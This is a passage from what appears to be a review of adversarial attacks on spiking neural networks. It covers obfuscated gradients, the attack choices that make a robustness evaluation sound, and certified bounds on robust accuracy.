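This shows that pooling affects how well the attack works, but we would expect that whether sparse gradients protect the network or only hinder the attacker. The paper acknowledges that obfuscated gradients may have influenced the results. It reports that the gradients had stable sizes, but a gradient of normal size can still point in the wrong direction.

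The input encoding is another possible cause. The networks use phase coding, in which successive spikes stand for a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of a pixel's brightness, like binary digits. A small change in brightness can flip several of these digits at once, and an attacker needs another approximation to carry a gradient back through them. A simple further test would be to transfer adversarial examples from the version with average pooling to the one with max pooling.

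### Testing a claim of robustness

An attack can show that an input is vulnerable but not that it is safe. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and additional attacks can lower that limit but never raise it. To get the tightest limit, evaluators should count an image as fooled if any of their attacks succeeds, as Liu and colleagues and Schmolli and colleagues did.

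The attacks should use both the surrogate gradient from training and surrogate gradients that adapt to the network under attack. Methods such as HART and RGA are useful to add, but they are poor substitutes for these surrogates because their assumptions may not fit the network's neurons.

Iterative attacks should run for at least 100 steps, preferably with results reported at several step counts to show whether accuracy is still falling. A flat curve is only weak evidence that the search has finished. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the loss levelled off under the other gradient methods but kept rising under ASSG, which began to converge only near 1,000 iterations. Attacks on networks with random spikes or noise should also average gradients over many random draws.

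Transferred attacks can get around a bad gradient in the victim by using a better one from another network. The best sources are probably a similar network trained with the same defence and an ANN of the same design. Attacks such as Square Attack query the network without using any gradients, but they need many forward passes, and a small change to the input often leaves an SNN's output unchanged.

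A certificate proves that no change within the budget can alter the prediction, which gives a lower limit on robust accuracy. One way to obtain a certificate is to calculate the range of values that each neuron's potential can take. This calculation uses no derivative, so obfuscated gradients cannot affect it. If a neuron has a potential of 0.6 and a threshold of 1, and permitted changes can add at most 0.3, it cannot fire. But if the changes could add 0.5, the neuron might or might not fire, and the calculation for the next layer has to allow for both. This uncertainty builds up over layers and time steps until the method can no longer certify inputs that may be safe.

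According to Liu and colleagues, training SNNs for certification remains difficult. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues addressed certification for rate-encoded networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks* (2024). The bounds behind sparsity regularization, MPD-SGR and threshold guarding are not certificates of this kind, so the accuracies reported for those defences are upper limits on robust accuracy.
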